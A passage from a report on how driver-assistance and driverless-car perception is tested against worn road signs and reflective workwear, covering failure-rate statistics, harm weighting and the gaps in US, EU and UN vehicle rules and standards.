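where ρ is the lidar return after correction for distance and angle. Earlier researchers fitted this formula to one type of stop sign. For other signs, Zhang, Owor and colleagues used a separate list of thresholds, including 0.735 for white on the most basic material. The formula converts 0.735 to a retroreflection of about 2, far below the legal 50, so the two sets of rules evidently rely on different calibrations. An authority should check a sample of flagged and unflagged signs with a handheld instrument before it trusts the system to decide on replacements.

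The wording of the best VLM's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.67 to 0.76 with human descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. This score measures agreement between words and doesn't show how many damaged signs the model missed. Comparing a new photograph with an older one of the same sign may be better for catching slow changes. Mok, de Silva and colleagues took this approach with English inspection records. Cleaning the sign or cutting back a branch often fixes the problem once someone knows about it.

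### Clothing standards

The main standards for high-visibility workwear, ANSI/ISEA 107 in the United States and EN ISO 20471 in Europe, specify colours, brightness and minimum areas of fluorescent and reflective material. They are meant to make the wearer easy for people to notice. The track test results are a reason to add a requirement that cameras with ordinary detectors can still recognize the wearer as a person at night.

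Under such a requirement, standards bodies could test several layouts of strips with the same total area, using several cars' detectors. They should accept a new layout only if human drivers notice the wearer at least as soon as before. A software update may remove the faults of today's detectors next year, while clothes designed around those faults would stay in use. Carmakers should therefore fix the detectors first, and the standards bodies could meanwhile supply them with a set of approved garments for testing.

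### Fixing vehicles or fixing roads

The first reason to fix vehicles is that road authorities cannot prevent some failures. A parked ambulance can hide a stop sign within seconds, and authorities cannot control what people wear. Even if an authority inspects every sign once a year and repairs damage as soon as it finds it, a sign damaged at a random time stays damaged for six months on average. Carmakers can update the software in a whole fleet within weeks, and they choose where to sell systems that depend on reading signs.

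Replacing a degraded sign helps every road user, including human drivers and owners of older cars that no longer get updates. It restores information that software can't reliably recover from a camera image of the old sign. Road maintenance also deals with fading, dirt and overgrown branches without anyone having to know which neural network a car uses. However, the money comes from public budgets, and small authorities already struggle to pay for inspections.

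Much of the disagreement is about who is responsible for signs in poor condition. For driver assistance, the legal minimum is a sensible dividing line. Carmakers should improve cars that can't read signs meeting the standard, and authorities should replace signs that fall below it. The EU's test of speed assistance already excludes signs with significant fading or damage. A driverless car needs a stricter rule because nobody is at the wheel to read those signs. It doesn't have to read every one, but it must recognize when it might have missed something and drive slowly enough to cope.

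## Deciding whether the test results are good enough

Whether test results are good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error can cause, how often the error happens, and how precisely the tests can measure that rate. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard may cause no harm, while a driverless car that doesn't brake for a person may kill them.

### Weighing the errors

If a driver-assistance system misses a stop sign, the driver can still see it. A driverless car may cross the junction at full speed, and whether it crashes depends on the other traffic. For speed-limit signs, the direction of the error matters most. A car that reads 30 as 80 may speed past a school, while one that reads 80 as 30 mainly risks being hit from behind. Braking for a false sign also risks a collision from behind, and this risk is greater on a motorway than in a side street. Failing to brake for a person is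 usually the worst error, and the injuries get much worse as the impact speed rises.

The harm also depends on whether a person is driving. When pedestrian AEB misses someone, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, unless they had come to rely on it. When it brakes for nothing, it creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. According to *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line, some of the 18 complaints about false braking in Freightliner trucks were about the truck coming to a complete stop in its lane. Carmakers therefore have a reason to make AEB brake only when a collision looks nearly certain. A robotaxi has no driver to brake if the system misses someone, so a miss rate that is tolerable for pedestrian AEB could be far too high for a driverless car.

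An average accuracy figure does not show these differences. In the table, which uses invented numbers, two systems each make 100 errors in the same 10,000 test cases, so both are 99% accurate.

| Error | Harm per error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread speed limit | 1 | 90 | 40 |
| Braking for a false sign | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Missed stop sign | 50 | 2 | 30 |
| Failure to brake for a person | 500 | 0 | 10 |
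| Total harm | | 230 | 6,640 |

System B does about 29 times as much harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, so a reviewer should change them and see whether the ranking holds. Here the ranking holds even if failing to brake for a person has a weight of only 50.

Real averages can mislead in the same way. IIHS found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen at night, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how many lives the system saves.

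A weighted total still lets a large improvement in one place offset a serious failure in another. The criteria should therefore include a separate maximum rate for each of the most serious errors, and the company should set these limits before it sees the results.

### How much a series of clean runs can show

Suppose a car stops for a dummy in three runs out of three. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

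p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A car that fails 60% of the time would still get through three runs without a failure about once in 16 attempts, so three clean runs can't rule out such a car. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large. The true rate may be much lower than this bound.

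The commercial sign tests used three runs for each combination, and AAA used five for each outfit. Tests this small are much better at revealing a high failure rate than at confirming a low one. If the true failure rate were 1%, three runs would include a failure only about 3% of the time, so even one failure strongly suggests that the rate is higher.

Allowing for an occasional failure requires more runs. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no failures, 93 with one or 124 with two. The tester must choose a plan in advance. A car with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the company may start again after each failed series, the chance of passing within five attempts is 22%.

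### Many runs with one sign or outfit

These bounds apply only to the conditions tested. If a car reads one stop sign correctly 299 times in the same light, the tester still knows very little about how well it reads other signs.

Suppose a car always misses 10% of the worn stop signs in a city and never misses the rest. A tester who picks one sign at random and drives past it 299 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. A tester who instead drives once past each of 59 signs chosen at random makes about a fifth as many runs and has only a 0.2% chance of seeing no failures.

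Most tests fall between these extremes, with several runs for each of several signs. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that they are worth is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per sign, and ρ measures how alike the results for one sign are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 signs, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55. If none fails, the upper bound is about 5%, not 1%.

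Testing a car 100 times with one orange suit can't establish how the car responds to suits with a different strip layout. Simulated runs also share any errors in the simulator, so a million of them may provide much less evidence than a million independent runs would.

Track tests alone are impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates, because showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Recording the braking distance gives more information from each run, and recorded drives let testers run the detector on many more signs and people than a track can provide.

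### From failure rates to expected harm

To combine the rates with exposure and severity, the tester can calculate the expected harm in a year as

H = N₁p₁c₁s₁ + N₂p₂c₂s₂ + …,

with one term for each situation. N is the number of encounters, p the failure rate, c the share of failures that lead to a crash, and s the harm per crash. The next table applies this to an imaginary fleet of robotaxis. Every input is illustrative, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

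| Situation | Encounters | Failure rate | Failures | Crashes per failure | Harm per crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn stop sign | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Speed limit that the car may read as higher | 10,000,000 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Object that looks like a stop sign | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1 in 400 | 5 | 25 |
| Person in the car's path at night, plain clothes | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
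| Person in the car's path at night, reflective strips | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 500 |

The total is 1,745. Misread speed limits make up more than half of all failures but cause about 1% of the harm. Only 1% of encounters with pedestrians involve people wearing reflective strips, but these encounters account for a third of the harm to pedestrians.

The company can also use the calculation to work out how many tests it needs. To reduce the expected harm to people in strips from 500 to 50, it has to bring the failure rate down to 0.5%. Showing this at the 95% level takes 598 clean runs, preferably with many different outfits. A company with only 59 clean runs hasn't met its own limit, although those runs don't show that its car is unsafe. It could do more tests, or keep its cars away from roadworks at night until it meets the limit.

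A fix can also make the total worse. Suppose retraining halves the failure rate for strips, which lowers the total by 250 units, but raises the rate for plain clothes from 0.1% to 0.13%, which adds 300. A track test would almost certainly not detect such a small increase, so the company also needs a large set of recordings of pedestrians in plain clothes.

The number of encounters is often the least reliable input. If the cars meet 600 people in stripes a year instead of 200, this group suffers more harm than everyone in plain clothes combined. NHTSA's query about Waymo and school buses depends on the same kind of figure.

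Expected harm shouldn't be the only criterion, because it can hide an unfair distribution. In this example, the car is 50 times as likely to miss a person in strips as a person in plain clothes, and the people in strips are mostly road workers who have to wear them. Expected harm is also hard to estimate for deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses how often and where to put up a counterfeit sign, which makes past frequency a poor guide. For attacks, it makes more sense to limit how much harm one determined person could do.

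### What the rules and ratings cover

None of the main rules, ratings and standards seems to prescribe a test that covers both degraded signs and varied clothing. FMVSS 127 is the US federal rule on automatic emergency braking. The EU has separate rules for speed assistance and automated driving, and a draft UN regulation also covers automated driving. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary standards for engineers and assessors.

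| Rule, rating or standard | Status in December 2026 | Degraded signs | Varied clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Applies from September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 | No sign tests | No |
| IIHS pedestrian rating | In use | No sign tests | No |
| Euro NCAP pedestrian tests | New version in use since January 2026 | No sign tests | Apparently not |
| Euro NCAP speed-limit test | In use since January 2026 | Only those that happen to be on the route | Not relevant |
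| EU speed assistance rules | In force | Excluded from the accuracy requirement | Not relevant |
| EU automated driving rules | In force since 2022 | No fixed set | No fixed set |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Mostly left to the company's argument | Mostly left to the company's argument |
| ISO 21448 (2022) and UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Voluntary | The company has to consider relevant hazards | The company has to consider relevant hazards |

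FMVSS 127 is strict but covers a narrow set of conditions. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to warn the driver and brake without touching a pedestrian mannequin at test speeds of up to 65 km/h. The mannequin may cross, stand still or walk along the road. The standard doesn't specify how many times to repeat each test or what share of runs may fail.

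The rule requires at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests and no more than 0.2 lux for dark tests. This leaves out street lighting of 10 or 20 lux, where the effect of clothing on the Mazda in the IIHS tests reversed. The rule also excludes rain, fog, driving towards a low sun and dirty sensors. Apart from the cars used to hide a child mannequin, the track has no objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path, so a car can pass without having to tell a person from a row of reflective posts.

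The track surface has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. By the earlier braking formula, a car travelling at 60 km/h on it needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are applied, compared with 47 metres on the slippery road. A detector can therefore pass the track test even if it detects people too late for the car to stop on a wet night.

Two tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The car travels at 80 km/h in both, and any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g. Neither test includes a poster, a reflection or a printed sign. The rule does require the car to warn its driver when an obstructed sensor, such as a dirty camera, reduces performance, but this warning doesn't help when the sign itself is dirty.

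On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031 for most carmakers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the change as a proposal open to public comment, although Land Line's report treats it as settled. The agency's early tests of 2025 models found that cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it has also asked for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

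IIHS awards points for the average speed reduction over three runs at each speed, and tests at night with both low and high beams, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*. A car that halves its speed in every run has the same average speed reduction as one that stops in half of its runs and doesn't slow in the rest, but the second car's average impact energy is twice as high because impact energy grows with the square of speed.

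FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards* reports that the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 earned a good pedestrian rating. The rating is encouraging, but the standard test dummies wear no reflective strips, so it doesn't show whether the new CX-5 brakes for pedestrians wearing them.

Euro NCAP has gone further in varying its tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the aim is to reward cars that work outside idealized conditions. ANCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), the Australasian version of the new protocol, defines its three levels. The standard range covers basic scenarios, the extended range changes speeds and impact positions, and the robustness layers add real-world complications. Laboratories then check the carmaker's claimed performance. The main headings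 for frontal collisions in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) are speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare, but not clothing.

Good results in Europe and the United States are not independent evidence about clothing, because Euro NCAP's pedestrian target follows ISO 19206-2:2018 and NIST lists the same standard among the documents that FMVSS 127 incorporates. A detector that does well on this target in both places may still miss a person in workwear.

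Euro NCAP's new road test is likely to include some of the worn signs that the EU's legal test excludes. ETSC, a European road-safety group, welcomes the change in *Euro NCAP* (2026). But a tester who wants to know how fading affects the car still has to select signs and measure their condition.

### Rules for automated driving

Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, approval authorities assess fully automated vehicles using track and road tests, an audit of the company's safety management, a review of its safety concept and reports from vehicles in use. The regulation doesn't specify which degraded signs to test or what the pedestrian targets should wear.

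The new UN rules give even more weight to the company's own evidence. They centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. A March 2026 meeting record from GlobalAutoRegs states that the rules rely more on this case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. The rules also accept results from simulators that the company has validated, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

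The UN regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. The UN's vehicle forum approved the text on 24 June 2026, and the UN notified the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The United States is not a party to the agreement. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles, on 26 June 2026.

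ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that has no broken parts but isn't good enough for the situation. A detector that misses a faded stop sign is a typical example. Engineers who follow the standard look for hazardous situations, both known and unknown, and show that the remaining risk meets criteria the company has set and justified. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a company could follow it carefully for faded signs and never test a sticker computed to fool the detector.

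UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It lists many things to consider and calls for independent assessment and continued checking of the company's assumptions after launch. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a buyer can't tell from a car's compliance with UL 4600 how often it fails to detect a person in a patterned coat, though the safety case itself might include this information.

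### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should first ask for a list of every run, not a summary. For each run, the list should give the sign or outfit used, its measured condition, the light, weather, speed, detection distance and result. A claim that a system reads 99% of faded signs is useless without a definition of "faded". The reviewer can then compare the test conditions with those on the roads and at the hours the car will operate. If it will drive at night in a city with street lighting, tests in daylight and total darkness don't cover most of its driving.

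The list should include runs that the company excluded and the reason for each exclusion. Suppose a company reports nine failures in 940 approaches, or 1.0%, after removing 60 approaches as invalid. If all 60 were failures, the failure rate would be 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%. Excluding a run because the dummy fell over is reasonable, but a reason such as "the sign was not sufficiently visible" may describe the condition being tested.

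Every result should include the exact software version and the hardware. The hardware details should cover headlamps, since IIHS applies its ratings of camera-based systems only to cars with the headlamps it tested. A different camera, windscreen or lamp supplier could change the image enough to require new tests. If the car uses a map, the reviewer also needs its version.

After an update, the company can replay the same recorded approaches through the old and new versions. It should compare the results case by case, because if failures fall from 20 to 18, the update may have fixed 14 cases and broken 12 others, and the new failures could involve more serious errors. Replays can't show how the car would brake, so the company should repeat track tests for cases where detection got worse or came later. It should also keep some test signs and outfits from its developers, and replace them from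 time to time, because otherwise the software may improve only on the test.

Monitoring on the road can miss failures because a car doesn't log a sign that it never detected. Comparing detections with the map and searching for late detections of people will still miss some cases, so staff should also watch a random sample of recordings. If they check 299 randomly chosen encounters with worn signs and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again 1%.

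The company should decide in advance which results will make it act. If it expects an average of two serious sign errors a month, six or more would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so six could trigger an investigation. A single error that could kill someone should be enough to trigger one. A repair needs the same monitoring as a new system, so NHTSA's query about Waymo's school-bus fix is relevant to other repairs too.

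### Fixed public tests or company safety arguments

A fixed public test is the same for every company, outsiders can repeat it, and it gives carmakers a clear reason to improve. In the first IIHS night test, in 2022, more than half of the 23 vehicles earned only a basic score or no credit, although 19 of the 23 did well by day. IIHS has since reported that carmakers are working on night performance in response to its ratings. A confidential safety case doesn't give companies the same incentive, because buyers can't compare it with a competitor's.

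The main weakness of fixed tests is that carmakers can design for them, as the Honda CR-V's night-time rating suggests. Fixed tests also change slowly. NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024, and it may not apply until 2031. Agreement is hard to reach because a pass mark has legal consequences. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. It also reports the industry's objections that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices, and a court challenge that has been on hold since February 2025.

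A safety case can address hazards that no public test includes. For example, a robotaxi company in Phoenix can leave out snow-covered signs and concentrate on faded signs, glare and ramp closures. It can also generate adversarial patterns using its own perception network. But it has to show that its tests are sufficient, which it wouldn't have to do if it were given a fixed test to pass.

But the company chooses the hazards, the criteria and much of the evidence, and it knows far more than the reviewer. Even an honest team can miss a problem it never thought to look for, as may have happened with reflective strips. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, supports the UN rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

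Fixed tests are easier to justify for pedestrian AEB and speed-limit displays, because these functions do nearly the same job in every car and adding outfits or worn signs to an existing test is fairly simple. Driverless cars need a safety case because no affordable set of tests could cover everything they do. The safety case should still include public tests of the basics, such as stopping for a worn stop sign and for a road worker at night.

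Testers can also make it harder for carmakers to design for the test by publishing a large pool of outfits and drawing some at random on the day. If a car fails with six outfits in a pool of 60, a draw of ten has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. The carmaker won't know which ten will be drawn, so it has good reason to make the car work with all 60.
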